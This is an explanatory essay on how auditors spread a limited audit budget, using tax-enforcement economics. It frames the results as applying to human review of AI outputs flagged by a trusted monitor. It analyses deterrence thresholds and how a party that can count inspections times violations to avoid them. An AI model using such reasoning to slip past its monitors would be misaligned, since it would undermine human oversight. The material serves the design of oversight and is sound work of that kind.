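# Uniform and Signal-Based Auditing: From Tax Enforcement to Human Review of AI Systems

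## What does an audit rule decide, and what does a uniform rule achieve?

An audit is a full check of a report against the facts behind it. Tax authorities audit returns, insurers investigate claims, and arms-control inspectors visit nuclear sites to see whether anyone has diverted material. In each case, someone submits a declaration that is much easier to write than to verify, and the auditor can usually check only a fraction of the declarations. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, audited 4.75 percent of individual returns in 1965 and 0.8 percent in 1990, according to *Tax Compliance*, a survey of the economic research by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998).

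Economists who study auditing ask how best to use such a small number of checks. In their models, the *audited party* is the taxpayer, claimant, firm or AI system whose reports or outputs the auditor may check. A *violation* is a false report, fraudulent claim or forbidden act that an audit would reveal, and the *penalty* is what the audited party loses when an audit reveals one. The *audit budget* is the number of reports the auditor can check in full. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) uses the same set-up under other names (an inspector, an inspectee and a limited number of inspections) and lists applications including disarmament, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution.

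An *audit rule* assigns each report a probability of being audited, which determines how a fixed budget of audits is spread across the reports. With N reports and B audits, the probabilities must add up to B, so an auditor who raises one report's probability must lower it for at least one other.

Under a *uniform rule* every report has the same probability, B/N. A ticket inspector who picks passengers by lot follows one. The IRS used to come close to it on a large scale: Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article on the university's research into auditing, describes a programme of 50,000 random audits every two or three years, in which examiners went through returns line by line and wanted to see the marriage certificate of anyone who claimed to be married. (Strictly, the IRS stratified the sample by the level and main source of income, so returns had equal chances only within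 a stratum.)

Under a *report-contingent rule*, whether a party is audited depends on what it declares. An employer who checks only expense claims above a certain amount uses such a rule, as would a tax authority that audited everyone who reported an income below a cut-off.

A *signal-contingent rule* bases audits on a sign of suspicion separate from the taxpayer's report. The IRS compares each return with the forms on which employers report wages, and audits the return if they don't match. It also gives returns a secret risk score, although that score is partly report-contingent because it draws on the taxpayer's own entries.

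### The deterrence threshold

Suppose that a violation is worth g to the audited party if the auditor misses it. If an audit finds it, the party loses the gain and pays a penalty F on top. Let p be the probability of an audit, and assume for now that an audit never fails to find a violation. The expected value of violating is then

(1 − p)g − pF.

Honesty is worth zero on this scale. The violation stops paying once pF is at least (1 − p)g, which rearranges to

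p ≥ g/(g + F).

The right-hand side is the *deterrence threshold*, the lowest audit probability at which a violation has no expected net gain. With g = 1 and F = 4, the threshold is 20 percent.

Often the budget fixes p, and the auditor needs to know how large the penalty F must be. Solving the same inequality for F gives F ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

| Audit probability | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
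| 50% | 1 × g |
| 20% | 4 × g |
| 10% | 9 × g |
| 5% | 19 × g |
| 1% | 99 × g |
| 0.8% (the IRS in 1990) | 124 × g |

Halving the audit rate therefore slightly more than doubles the penalty the auditor needs. At tax authorities' actual audit rates, the required multiples are very large, and no legislature sets ordinary tax penalties anywhere near them.

The threshold also assumes a perfect audit. If an audit finds an existing violation only with probability d, the party cares about the product pd, so the auditor has to divide the threshold by d. If audits miss half of all violations, a 20 percent threshold rises to 40 percent. Even the IRS's line-by-line random audits missed potentially large amounts of unreported tax, according to Andreoni and colleagues.

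### Where the model comes from

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. The offender compares what he expects to get from the offence with what the same time and effort would earn him elsewhere. On this view, people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, not because they have a special psychology. The expected cost of an offence depends on both the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment.

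Becker asked how much enforcement a society should buy. He added up the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, and looked for the probability of conviction and the punishment that minimise the total. Some offences remain at that minimum because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. He also found that offenders who are indifferent to risk respond only to the product of probability and punishment. (Becker's punishment is everything the offender loses on conviction, which in the notation above is g + F, so the offence stops paying when p(g + F) = g.) Police and courts are expensive, while a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them.

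The choice of audit rule matters because penalties are limited. If they were not, an auditor with a tiny budget could always deter cheating by raising the penalty. The Caltech article pointed out that this would lead to a tax system that tortures and hangs its few convicted cheats. The models it describes cap punishment: taxes and fines together may not exceed the taxpayer's income. With F capped, the threshold cannot fall below a certain level, so the auditor has to get the remaining deterrence from p, the audit probability that the rule assigns.

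Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo carried Becker's approach over to tax evasion in 1972. Looking back on the model, Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, describes it as a choice between two assets. Income that the taxpayer reports is the safe asset, since the tax on it is certain. Income that he hides is the risky one. If t is the tax rate and θ the higher rate that he pays on hidden income when the authority discovers it, then each hidden dollar gains him t when it escapes notice and costs him θ − t when it does not. He hides some income if

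t > pθ,

which is the same threshold as before with g = t and F = θ − t. If θ is twice t, evasion pays at any probability below one half.

Risk aversion does not appear in this condition because the taxpayer can hide as little as he likes, and the stakes on the first hidden dollar are too small for his attitude to risk to matter. It does affect how much he hides. Where a violation is all or nothing, an audit probability somewhat below g/(g + F) is enough to deter a risk-averse party, so the formula calls for more auditing than is needed.

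Allingham and Sandmo also showed that evasion falls when either p or θ rises. A higher tax rate has an ambiguous effect in their version, because it raises the reward for hiding a dollar but also leaves the taxpayer poorer and so more cautious. The model is a natural starting point here because p is constant. Nothing the taxpayer writes on the return changes his chance of an audit, so the model is a theory of the uniform rule.

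The model predicts far more cheating than actually occurs. Andreoni and colleagues give the usual American civil penalty in the 1990s as 20 percent of the underpaid tax, and 75 percent for fraud. With the evaded tax as g, these penalties imply thresholds of 83 and 57 percent. The actual audit rate was around 1 percent, so the model predicts that nearly everybody would cheat. Yet when the IRS audited a random sample of returns for 1988, it found that 53 percent of households had paid the right amount and 7 percent had paid too much. If honest underpayments were about as common as overpayments, roughly two-thirds of taxpayers had meant to pay correctly.

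Sandmo offers several explanations. The average audit rate understates p for most income, because employers report wages directly to the tax authority, and a worker who leaves them out is almost certain to be discovered. People may also overestimate their chances of an audit. Another possibility is that some have a conscience, which Sandmo models as a cost c that the taxpayer bears for evading, whether or not anyone finds out. This lowers the threshold to (g − c)/(g + F). With g = 1, F = 4 and c = 0.5, the audit rate needed to deter evasion falls from 20 percent to 10 percent.

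Reporting by employers and banks probably explains a lot of this, but not all of it. It covered about three-quarters of the income Americans should have declared for 1992, and the IRS estimated that they declared 91.7 percent of that income. Even if they declared all of the covered income, they must have declared about two-thirds of the rest, where the chance of discovery was much lower. The threshold is best read as the point at which a party that cares only about g and F stops gaining from violations, since many people stay honest well below it.

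*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) made the cost of auditing part of the contract between two parties. One party has a random income that only he can see, and the other can learn it only if someone pays for an audit. Before the income arrives, the two agree on when there will be an audit and who will then pay what. Wherever the contract provides for no audit, the payment has to be constant, because otherwise the informed party would claim whichever unaudited income carried the smallest payment. The best contract with a non-random audit rule requires an audit for low incomes but not for high ones. Townsend saw this pattern in familiar arrangements. A firm pays its bondholders a fixed sum and submits to a costly inspection only when it defaults, and a policyholder files no claim for a loss smaller than the deductible.

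He then used an example with two possible incomes to show that random auditing can do better. Suppose the contract requires an audit of every low claim and takes everything from anyone whose claim is false. A party with the high income is then much better off telling the truth, so the auditor can check only some of the low claims. As long as the probability of an audit stays high enough, lying remains unattractive, and each skipped audit saves its cost. Townsend wrote that this limits the force of his results for fixed rules.

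His contracts depend on *commitment*, the auditor's ability to bind itself to a rule before reports arrive and follow it afterwards. Nobody lies under such a contract, so each audit only confirms what the auditor already believed. An auditor free to change its mind would therefore be tempted to skip the audits and save the money. The deterrence threshold also assumes commitment, since p can deter only someone who expects the auditor to follow the rule.

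### A uniform rule applied to 1,000 reports

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports contain violations, and an auditor can check 50 reports. The reports could be tax returns, insurance claims, or the outputs of an AI system. In the AI case, one model does the work, a monitor (a second model or program that the developer trusts more) scores how suspicious each output is, and people check a few of the outputs in full.

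Under a uniform rule the auditor ignores any such score and draws 50 reports by lot. Each report has a 5 percent chance of an audit, so the auditor finds 20 × 0.05 = 1 violation on average, and the other 49 audits go to honest reports. The average *hit rate*, the share of audits that find a violation, is therefore 2 percent, the same as the share of violations among all the reports. Results vary from draw to draw. The auditor finds no violations about 35 percent of the time, exactly one about 38 percent of the time, and two or more about 26 percent of the time.

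To see the effect on deterrence, let every party have g = 1 and F = 4, as before. The uniform rule audits 5 percent of parties, below the 20 percent threshold, so a violation has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, three-quarters of its value with no auditing. To reach the threshold, the auditor would need either 200 audits or a penalty of 19. Each additional audit finds another 0.02 violations on average, starting with the first, but no violations are deterred until the budget reaches 200 audits, when all 20 are deterred at once. This sudden jump occurs because every party has the same g. If gains differ, a 5 percent audit rate with F = 4 already deters violations worth up to about 0.21, but not the more lucrative ones.

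The 5 percent figure also requires that the audited parties cannot see how much of the budget is left. Von Stengel analyses inspectors whose visits the other side can count, and the smallest case, with two periods and one inspection, shows the problem. The inspectee gains 1 from a violation the inspector misses and loses 1 from one he catches, so a 50 percent chance of inspection is just enough to deter him. An inspector who secretly picks the period by tossing a coin meets that threshold. But if the inspectee can see the visits, he can wait for the second period and violate only if the inspection has already happened. This happens half the time, so his expected gain is 1/2. The inspector does best by visiting in the first period with probability 1/3, but the inspectee can still expect to gain 1/3. An auditor with 1,000 reports avoids this by waiting until every report is in before drawing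 the 50 to audit, or by selecting each report independently with a 5 percent chance, though the second method meets the budget only on average.

A uniform rule can also be used to estimate how common violations are. Because reports are selected without regard to their contents, the share of violations among the audited reports is an unbiased estimate of the share among all reports. Andreoni and colleagues call the IRS's random audits the most widely trusted source on tax evasion for this reason, and the IRS built its risk score from them. But a useful estimate requires far more than 50 audits. If the true rate is 2 percent, a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. With 50,000 audits, as in the IRS programme, the standard error would be about 0.06 of a point.

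## When does it pay to let the report decide who is audited?

Nobody gains by overstating what he owes, so auditing people who report a large tax bill deters no one. A uniform rule still audits them as often as people who claim to owe nothing. A report-contingent rule lets the authority move those audits to the reports that a liar would make.

Suppose half of 1,000 taxpayers owe 20 and the other half owe nothing. A caught evader pays the tax plus a fine of 20, so the deterrence threshold is 20/(20 + 20), or 50 percent. A uniform rule needs 500 audits to reach that threshold, and about half of them go to people who have declared the full 20. Suppose the authority instead audits only returns that say "I owe nothing." If everyone is honest, there are 500 of these, so the authority needs only 250 audits to give a would-be evader the same 50 percent chance of being audited.

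With a fixed budget, letting the report decide who is audited raises more revenue in this example. If the authority spreads 250 audits over everyone, the audit probability is 25 percent and all 500 people who owe tax evade it. The authority catches 125 of them and collects 40 from each, for a total of 5,000. If it uses the same 250 audits only on the "I owe nothing" returns, all 500 pay the 20 they owe and it collects 10,000.

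### The cut-off rule

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, studied this idea as a cut-off rule, in which the authority announces an income level and audits only people who report less. They proved that for any random rule, there is a cut-off rule that serves the authority at least as well, and sometimes better. They also showed that if taxes and fines are lump sums (fixed amounts that do not vary with income), cut-off rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports. The first result also holds when taxes are proportional to income.

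The easiest case is a lump-sum tax. Everyone owes the same amount, and anyone who has less than that hands over what he has. A taxpayer can pay less only by reporting an income below the tax, so only those reports are worth auditing.

Under a proportional tax, almost any report could come from a richer person who is lying, and the authority has to decide how far up the income scale to enforce. Andreoni and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which the authority sets a cut-off income as high as its budget allows. It audits reports below the cut-off with a probability just high enough to deter evasion, which is 1/(1 + f) if the fine is f for each dollar of evaded tax. People whose true income is below the cut-off then report it honestly. Everyone with a higher income reports exactly the cut-off, pays tax on that amount, and faces no audit.

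For example, suppose 1,000 people have incomes spread evenly between 0 and 100, the tax rate is 20 percent, and the fine equals the evaded tax. The total tax due is 10,000, and the threshold is again 50 percent. Below the threshold, a uniform rule deters nobody, so everyone reports zero and the authority's only revenue comes from the people it catches.

| Audits | Revenue, uniform rule | Highest cut-off the budget allows | Revenue, cut-off rule |
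|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 3,600 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 50 | 7,500 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The two rules tie in the last row. When the authority wants honesty from everyone and incomes are spread this finely, almost every report is one that someone richer would want to make, so the cut-off rule saves no audits. The cut-off rule helps most when the budget is small, or when many people make a report that no liar would choose, as in the first example.

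Spreading the audits more thinly loses money. Suppose the authority with 100 audits checks low reports at 25 percent, half the threshold. Everyone with an income under 40 now reports zero, including the 200 people who used to report honestly, and revenue falls from 3,600 to 3,200. At 10 percent, everybody reports zero, and the result is the same as under the uniform rule.

The derivation assumes that taxpayers care only about expected money, that fines are proportional to the evaded tax, and that the authority commits to the rule in advance. The result also depends on the distribution of incomes. Raising the cut-off slightly brings in a little more tax from everyone above it, but requires auditing the people it newly covers. In the example, this trade-off gets steadily worse as the cut-off rises, because fewer people remain above it. If the trade-off improves over some range, a single cut-off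 may not be best. Andreoni and colleagues cite a proof by Isabel Sánchez and Joel Sobel that the best rule can then have two steps, with a lower audit probability on the second. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), which derives the cut-off rule for company profits, finds that if the return to wider coverage keeps rising within a class of firms, the authority should extend its audits either to the whole class or to none of it.

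### Why not audit every low report?

In Caltech's description of the original rule, everyone who reports an income below the cut-off is certain to be audited. With lump-sum taxes, this makes sense because fines cannot exceed what a person has. If someone's income is just above the tax, a fine can take little more from him than the tax would, so only a near-certain audit will stop him from claiming that he cannot pay.

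With other taxes, auditing every return below the cut-off is usually wasteful. If the authority in the table used its 100 audits this way, it could cover only incomes up to 10, and revenue would be 1,900, slightly less than under the uniform rule. As in Townsend's two-income example, the authority can skip some of these audits without making it profitable to lie, and use the audits it saves to cover more incomes.

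*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out what an authority could achieve if it could choose the payment due on each report, the chance of an audit, and the payment after an audit. In the model, the authority does not know what people own. Audits are costly but reveal wealth without error, and nobody can pay more than he has.

In their example, half the population has a wealth of 1, a quarter has 2 and a quarter has 3, and an audit costs 1. The scheme that raises the most revenue after audit costs looks like this:

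| Reported wealth | Payment up front | Chance of audit | Total payment if audited and honest | Expected amount kept if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | no audit | 0.8 |

Anyone caught lying loses everything. Somebody with 3 who claims to have 1 pays 1 and keeps 2 if he isn't audited, which happens 40 percent of the time, so he keeps 0.8 on average. If he claims to have 2, he keeps 1 with a probability of 80 percent, which also averages 0.8. Either way, he does no better than by telling the truth. Somebody with 2 who claims to have 1 keeps 1 with a probability of 40 percent, and he also does no better than by telling the truth.

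This scheme brings in 1.1 per person after audit costs. Without randomness, the most the authority can raise is 1. It can get that by taking 1 from everyone and never auditing, or by demanding 2 and auditing everyone who claims to have only 1. In the second case, the audits cost as much as it collects from the poor.

The most surprising number in the table is the zero in the middle row, where an honest person with 2 hands over all of it and gets all of it back if the authority audits him. By giving refunds to people whom an audit shows to be honest, the authority can raise the up-front payment on a report without changing the honest person's expected payment. A richer person who makes the same report falsely pays the higher amount and never qualifies for the refund, so lying becomes less attractive and the authority can audit less.

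Without a limit on refunds, the authority would offer huge rewards with tiny probabilities, the equivalent of Becker's enormous fine with a reward in place of the penalty. In the example, its revenue would approach 1.125 without ever reaching it. Border and Sobel therefore ruled out net payments to the taxpayer.

Within that limit, they proved that in every efficient scheme, payments rise with reported wealth and audit probabilities fall. Under these schemes, the authority never audits the highest reports, may audit the lowest ones with certainty, and generally audits some in between at random. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) treats the problem without an explicit report. The taxpayer instead chooses an advance payment, and its size determines both the chance of an audit and the refund.

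Kim Border did not expect refunds ever to become law. He told Caltech's magazine that it might not be fair for the government to throw dice and reward some honest people but not others. A refund also requires a promise that is hard to believe, since the authority has just paid for an audit and has the money in hand. Border and Sobel showed that if the only credible promise is to take everything after an audit, a scheme without randomness does as well as any other. So in their model the gain from random auditing depends on the authority being trusted to give money back. (For the brigands, they suggested an oath to a strong and vindictive god.)

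The cut-off example requires less than that. The fine there is fixed by law and honest people lose nothing in an audit, so the authority can audit with a probability below one without giving any refunds.

Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, extended the analysis to people who dislike risk, and to insurers who can check a policyholder's loss at a cost. Random audits and rewards for honesty remain optimal under very general conditions. Taking a little money from people who aren't audited and giving it to those whom an audit finds honest exposes honest people to only a small gamble, which barely hurts them, while liars lose money whenever they escape an audit. Large gambles hurt people who dislike risk, so it is generally no longer best to take everything up front or to refund all of it.

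The pattern of audit probabilities falling as reported income rises is less robust. Mookherjee and Png constructed a case with three incomes in which the best audit probability does not fall steadily. Auditing low reports more is therefore a proven rule only for risk-neutral people, though it is a reasonable starting point for others.

### Who bears the audits

The cut-off rule has two awkward consequences, both visible in the example with 100 audits. The first is that the authority audits only honest people. The 200 taxpayers with incomes below 20 report truthfully, and half of them are audited. The other 800 understate their incomes and are never audited, so 6,400 of the 10,000 due goes unpaid. The authority's hit rate would be zero, and it could not detect the missing money from its records. It could detect the problem by auditing a few reports chosen at random from all those filed.

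Without these audits, richer people would report even less. But as with Townsend's contracts, the rule works only if the authority is committed to carrying out the audits.

The second consequence is what Andreoni and colleagues call a regressive bias. The statutory tax in the example is 20 percent for everyone. With a cut-off at 20, somebody with an income of 10 pays 2, which is the full 20 percent. Everybody above the cut-off pays 4, which is 10 percent of an income of 40 and 4 percent of an income of 100. The table understates the burden on low earners, because the model leaves out the trouble an audit causes an honest person, such as having to find three years of receipts.

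An authority can reduce the bias by sorting taxpayers into classes, such as by occupation, and giving each class its own cut-off. A surgeon who reports 50 may then be well below the cut-off for surgeons, while a shop assistant who reports 30 is above the cut-off for shop assistants. Andreoni and colleagues cite Suzanne Scotchmer's proof that the effective tax can be progressive overall when classes have separate cut-offs. Within each class, the tax still falls more heavily on the poorer members.

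### What if people settle on the worst outcome for the auditor?

At an audit probability of exactly 50 percent, a taxpayer who owes 20 expects to lose the same amount whether he lies or pays, and the calculations so far assume that he pays. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes the opposite. An audit rule can allow several equilibria, or patterns of reports where nobody could do better by changing his own. The paper assumes that people settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

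Das and colleagues study welfare benefits and credit, where people lie to get more. In their smallest example, half the applicants are entitled to a benefit of 1 and half to a benefit of 2. A false claim for 2 costs the applicant 4 if an audit finds it, and each audit costs the agency 1. At an audit probability of 25 percent, applicants no longer gain by lying. Just above that, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25 percent, everyone may lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. The agency should therefore audit with a probability slightly above 25 percent. No rule is exactly optimal, because the agency could always move a little closer to 25 percent, so Das and colleagues look for rules that come as close as desired to the best possible payoff.

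With more than two kinds of claim, their near-optimal rule equalises the payoff from lying across the tempting reports. Say the benefits are 100, 200 and 300, and an applicant caught in any false claim loses 400. A false claim for 200 is worth 200 − 400p, and a false claim for 300 is worth 300 − 400p. To keep people who are entitled to 100 honest, the agency has to push both below 100, which takes audit probabilities just over 25 percent for the 200 claims and just over 50 percent for the 300 claims. It leaves claims for 100 alone. If it audited the largest claims more heavily than this, liars would simply ask for 200, and the extra audits would achieve nothing. (The rule leaves one claim very slightly more attractive than the others, so that the agency knows which one any remaining liars will choose.)

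The agency may also decide that making everyone report honestly is too expensive. If very few people are entitled to only 100, it can let them lie and keep just the 200 group honest. It then needs to audit only claims for 300, at a rate a little over 25 percent.

Das and colleagues also asked whether the agency gains by adapting its rule to the share of applicants who make each claim. Adaptive and non-adaptive rules are both report-contingent, and both are set in advance. A non-adaptive rule fixes the audit probability for each kind of claim, while an adaptive rule specifies how those probabilities will change with the mix of claims that comes in, so that a sudden rush of large claims could trigger more audits.

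They found no gain from adapting under two assumptions. First, penalties must not grow more than proportionally with benefits, so if one claim pays twice as much as another, its penalty may be at most twice as large. Second, there must be so many applicants that no single one can shift the distribution. Each applicant then takes the audit probabilities as given and responds only to them. The agency could therefore come as close as it likes to the behaviour produced by any adaptive rule by announcing suitable probabilities from the start.

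That result applies to an agency that can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price. The authority in the first example instead has a hard budget of 250 audits, enough to check half of the 500 "I owe nothing" returns that arrive if everyone is honest. If everyone lies, 1,000 such returns arrive and the authority can check only a quarter of them. Lying is then profitable, so universal evasion is an equilibrium too.

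Das and colleagues prove that below a minimum budget, this bad equilibrium exists under every rule that fits the budget and treats identical reports alike. In the example, their formula gives a minimum of 500 audits, the same number as the uniform rule needs. With slightly more than 500 available, the authority can deter everyone even under worst-case assumptions, and it will then carry out only about 250 of them. An authority that can call in extra examiners when reported incomes look suspiciously low already has this reserve capacity. One with a fixed staff has to hope that taxpayers expect each other to be honest.

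## What does an independent sign of suspicion add?

An audit rule based only on what taxpayers report has to treat identical returns alike, even if one comes from a surgeon who hides most of her income and the other from a shop assistant who earns only what he reports. A second source of information, such as a person's occupation or a form from an employer, lets the tax authority tell them apart. For now, we assume that taxpayers cannot influence this second source.

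### Audit classes

The simplest way to use a signal is to sort taxpayers before reading their returns, as the tax authority does in Scotchmer's *Audit Classes and Tax Enforcement Policy* (1987).

The earlier example had 1,000 incomes spread evenly between 0 and 100, a 20 percent tax and a 50 percent threshold. With a single cut-off and 100 audits, the authority collected 3,600 of the 10,000 due. Now suppose that everyone who earns less than 50 is a shop assistant, everyone who earns more is a surgeon, and the authority knows each person's occupation.

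No honest surgeon reports less than 50. The authority can threaten to audit half of all surgeons' reports below 50, and as long as surgeons believe the threat, none will file such a report and the threat will use no audits. Every surgeon therefore pays at least 10, which brings in 5,000 without any audits. The authority does best to split its 100 audits evenly between the classes. It can then set a cut-off of 10 for shop assistants and 60 for surgeons, and revenue rises to 6,800.

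Using two classes also shifts the tax burden toward higher earners. The lower-earning half of the population pays 7.2 percent of its income in tax, down from 12.8 percent with the single cut-off, and the upper half pays 15.7 percent, up from 5.3 percent. The tax is still regressive within each class. For example, a surgeon with an income of 60 pays the full 20 percent, while one with an income of 100 pays 12 percent.

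Boserup and Pinje (2012) explain in *Tax Evasion, Information Reporting, and the Regressive Bias Prediction* that the direction of the overall bias depends on how well the signal predicts income and on how the authority divides its audits between the classes.

An authority can also sort taxpayers into classes by their source of income. *Optimal Auditing with Heterogeneous Income* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 1997) found that the best policy sets a separate cut-off for each source and audits more intensely the sources that are easier to monitor. People with different sources of income then report very differently, and the authority no longer audits only honest people, which it did under the single cut-off.

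### How good does the signal have to be?

In *Auditing with Signals* (2002), the same two economists modeled a tax authority that receives a free signal correlated with each taxpayer's true income and can commit to an audit rule in advance. Their main result is that the regressive bias may become progressive. The 1999 version discussed how progressivity depends on the amount of information in the signal.

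To show that dependence in the example, suppose some people in each half of the population have the other half's label, since occupation is an imperfect guide to income. The authority still has 100 audits and sets the best cut-off for each label.

| Share of people with the wrong label | Revenue | Tax as a share of income, lower half | Tax as a share of income, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 3,600 | 12.8% | 5.3% |
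| 40% | 4,017 | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| 25% | 5,300 | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| 0% | 6,800 | 7.2% | 15.7% |

When a quarter of the labels are wrong, 125 of the 500 "surgeons" earn less than 50. Their low reports are honest, but the authority has to audit half of them to deter the real high earners from making the same reports, which uses 62.5 of its 100 audits. The signal still raises revenue by almost half, but the two halves of the population now pay about the same share of their incomes. With 40 percent of the labels wrong, a weaker regressive bias returns. So a poor signal can be worth having for the revenue even if it does not make the system progressive.

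Zilberman (2011), in *Audits or Distortions*, describes what happens if the authority relies entirely on a signal. In his model it can see how many workers a business employs as well as the profit that the owner reports. If it uses only reported profits, it audits the low end. If it uses only the number of workers, it audits the larger firms and ignores the smaller ones. When it combines the two in the best way, the chance of an audit can rise with the owner's ability up to a point and then drop to zero. (Employment is not fully independent of the audited party, since an owner can hire fewer people to look less profitable.)

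Danish tax data allow a test of Scotchmer's pattern. Employers and banks in Denmark report so much that the tax agency can send people prefilled returns. Zilberman cites Danish evasion rates of 0.3 percent for income that a third party reports and 41.6 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Boserup and Pinje treated each level of third-party-reported income as a separate audit class. They used data from an experiment in which the agency thoroughly audited a random sample of taxpayers without warning.

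*Tax Evasion, Information Reporting, and the Regressive Bias Hypothesis* (2011) found a regressive bias within the classes and a progressive one between them, which roughly cancelled out. In the 2012 version, the progressive bias was stronger, so effective rates were progressive overall. The first version also estimates the value of the signal for the median evader, who had about 280,000 kroner of income reported by third parties and claimed about 25,000 in deductions that nobody else had confirmed. The gap between this person's statutory and effective tax rates was 2.2 percentage points, and it would have been 9.1 points without any third-party reports.

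These effective rates depend partly on a model. Boserup and Pinje did not know each person's chance of being audited, so they estimated it from warning flags that the agency's computer attaches to returns. They then scaled the result to an overall audit rate of 3.45 percent, which came from their own simulation. So the direction of the two biases is more reliable than their size.

*A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment that compared all three kinds of audit rule. The participants were 200 people, mostly students, in the Czech city of Brno. Each received a random income between 0 and 200 crowns, decided how much to declare, and paid 60 percent of the declared amount in tax. Anyone who failed an audit lost all the income they had hidden. These stakes imply a threshold of 60 percent, and the average chance of an audit was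 designed to be 40 percent in every version.

In the random version, everyone had the same 40 percent chance of being audited. In the report-contingent version, people were audited more often if they declared less than the others in their group of five. In the signal version, they were audited more often if they hid more than the others. Theory predicted average declarations of 0, 50 and about 60 crowns in the three versions, respectively, out of an average income of 100.

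Compliance followed the predicted order and was highest in the signal version. Poorer participants faced more audits than richer ones when selection depended on declarations alone, and fewer when it used the signal. The signal raised revenue and reduced inequality, while the rule based on declarations alone had only small and statistically insignificant effects on either. However, the test favored the signal, because the experimenters calculated the audit probabilities from what people had actually hidden and relied on the lottery that followed to imitate a real signal's errors. Their result applies to a signal that is noisy but right on average.

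### Signals about individual reports

Audit classes are based on a forecast of what someone earns. A signal can also concern the return itself, such as a bank statement that doesn't match it. Such a signal reduces the number of audits needed because honest returns trigger it less often than false ones.

In the first report-contingent example, the authority needed 250 audits to deter everyone, because it had to check half of the 500 honest "I owe nothing" returns. Suppose a signal flags 80 percent of false "I owe nothing" returns and 20 percent of true ones. The authority then audits 62.5 percent of flagged returns and no others. A liar's chance of an audit is 0.8 × 0.625, which is still 50 percent. Only 100 of the honest returns are flagged, so the authority carries out about 63 audits.

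The saving is a factor of four because a flag is four times as common on false returns as on true ones. A sign's *likelihood ratio* is its frequency among violations divided by its frequency among honest reports, which is four for this flag.

Kumacheva's *Tax Auditing Using Statistical Information about Taxpayers* builds on *Auditing with Signals* and uses a similar yes-or-no signal. Its model requires the average audit probability among everyone who files the same return to reach the threshold. Under that condition, the authority in the example would still need 250 audits, and the flag would change only who is audited. The condition is stricter than necessary because a liar's return is more likely than the average return to be flagged.

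### Ranking reports by suspicion

Real auditors usually have many signs to weigh up. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, worked out the best rule for an insurer with several signs to go on. In their model, someone who has had no accident can file a false claim. People differ in how guilty they would feel about this, as in Sandmo's model, and they commit fraud if the expected gain outweighs the guilt. The insurer sees a set of warning signs, or red flags, on each claim and can send the claim to a special investigation unit that always discovers the truth. It wants to minimise the total cost of investigations and payouts on undetected fraud.

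The first step is to rank every possible combination of red flags by its likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is fraudulent given its flags equal the odds before anyone looked at the flags, multiplied by this ratio, so a higher ratio always means a higher probability of fraud.

The running example has 1,000 reports, 20 violations and 50 audits. Suppose that a score, which in the AI case would come from the monitor, sorts the reports into four groups:

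| Score | Violations | Honest reports | Share that are violations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 4 | 60% | 73.5 |
| High | 6 | 34 | 15% | 8.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 146 | 2.7% | 1.3 |
| Low | 4 | 796 | 0.5% | 0.25 |

The second step is to audit every report above some threshold in this ranking and none below it. Dionne and colleagues prove that this is the best form for the rule. To see why, suppose an auditor checks all 150 reports in the medium group and finds 4 violations. He could have found 4 on average by checking about 27 reports from the high group. If he moves his audits there, the overall chance that a violation leads to an audit stays the same, so people are just as deterred, and he does about 123 fewer audits. He can keep making swaps like this until no unaudited report is more suspicious than an audited one. He might need to draw lots, but only among reports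 exactly at the threshold.

The proof also covers an insurer with a fixed budget, whose threshold falls where the money runs out. In the example, the very high and high groups together contain exactly 50 reports. They include 12 of the 20 violations and 38 of the 980 honest reports. The auditor therefore catches 12 violations, compared with an average of 1 under the uniform rule, and his hit rate is 24 percent instead of 2 percent.

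With the same 50 audits, the chance that a violator is audited rises from 5 to 60 percent, above the 20 percent threshold. The expected value of a violation falls from 0.75 under the uniform rule to 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2.

### The ROC curve

The third step is to choose the threshold. With a lower threshold, the auditor checks more violations but also more honest reports. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, with the share of honest reports that the auditor checks on the horizontal axis and the share of violations checked on the vertical axis.

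In the example, the curve starts at the origin, where the auditor checks nothing. If he audits only the very high group, he checks 0.4 percent of honest reports and 30 percent of violations. Adding the high group raises these shares to 3.9 and 60 percent, and adding the medium group raises them to 18.8 and 80 percent. The curve ends in the top right corner, where he checks everything.

A uniform rule always lies on the diagonal because it gives honest reports and violations the same chance of being audited. With 50 audits, it is at 5 percent on both axes. The height of the curve above the diagonal shows how much better the score is than random selection, so a score with no information would also lie on the diagonal.

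The slope of each stretch of the curve is the likelihood ratio of the group that the auditor is adding. The curve is steep at first and then flattens because he starts with the groups that have the highest ratios. A larger budget therefore brings diminishing returns. With 200 audits he catches 16 violations, only 4 more than with 50. The uniform rule would catch 4 with 200 audits, so the score still catches four times as many, down from twelve times as many with 50 audits.

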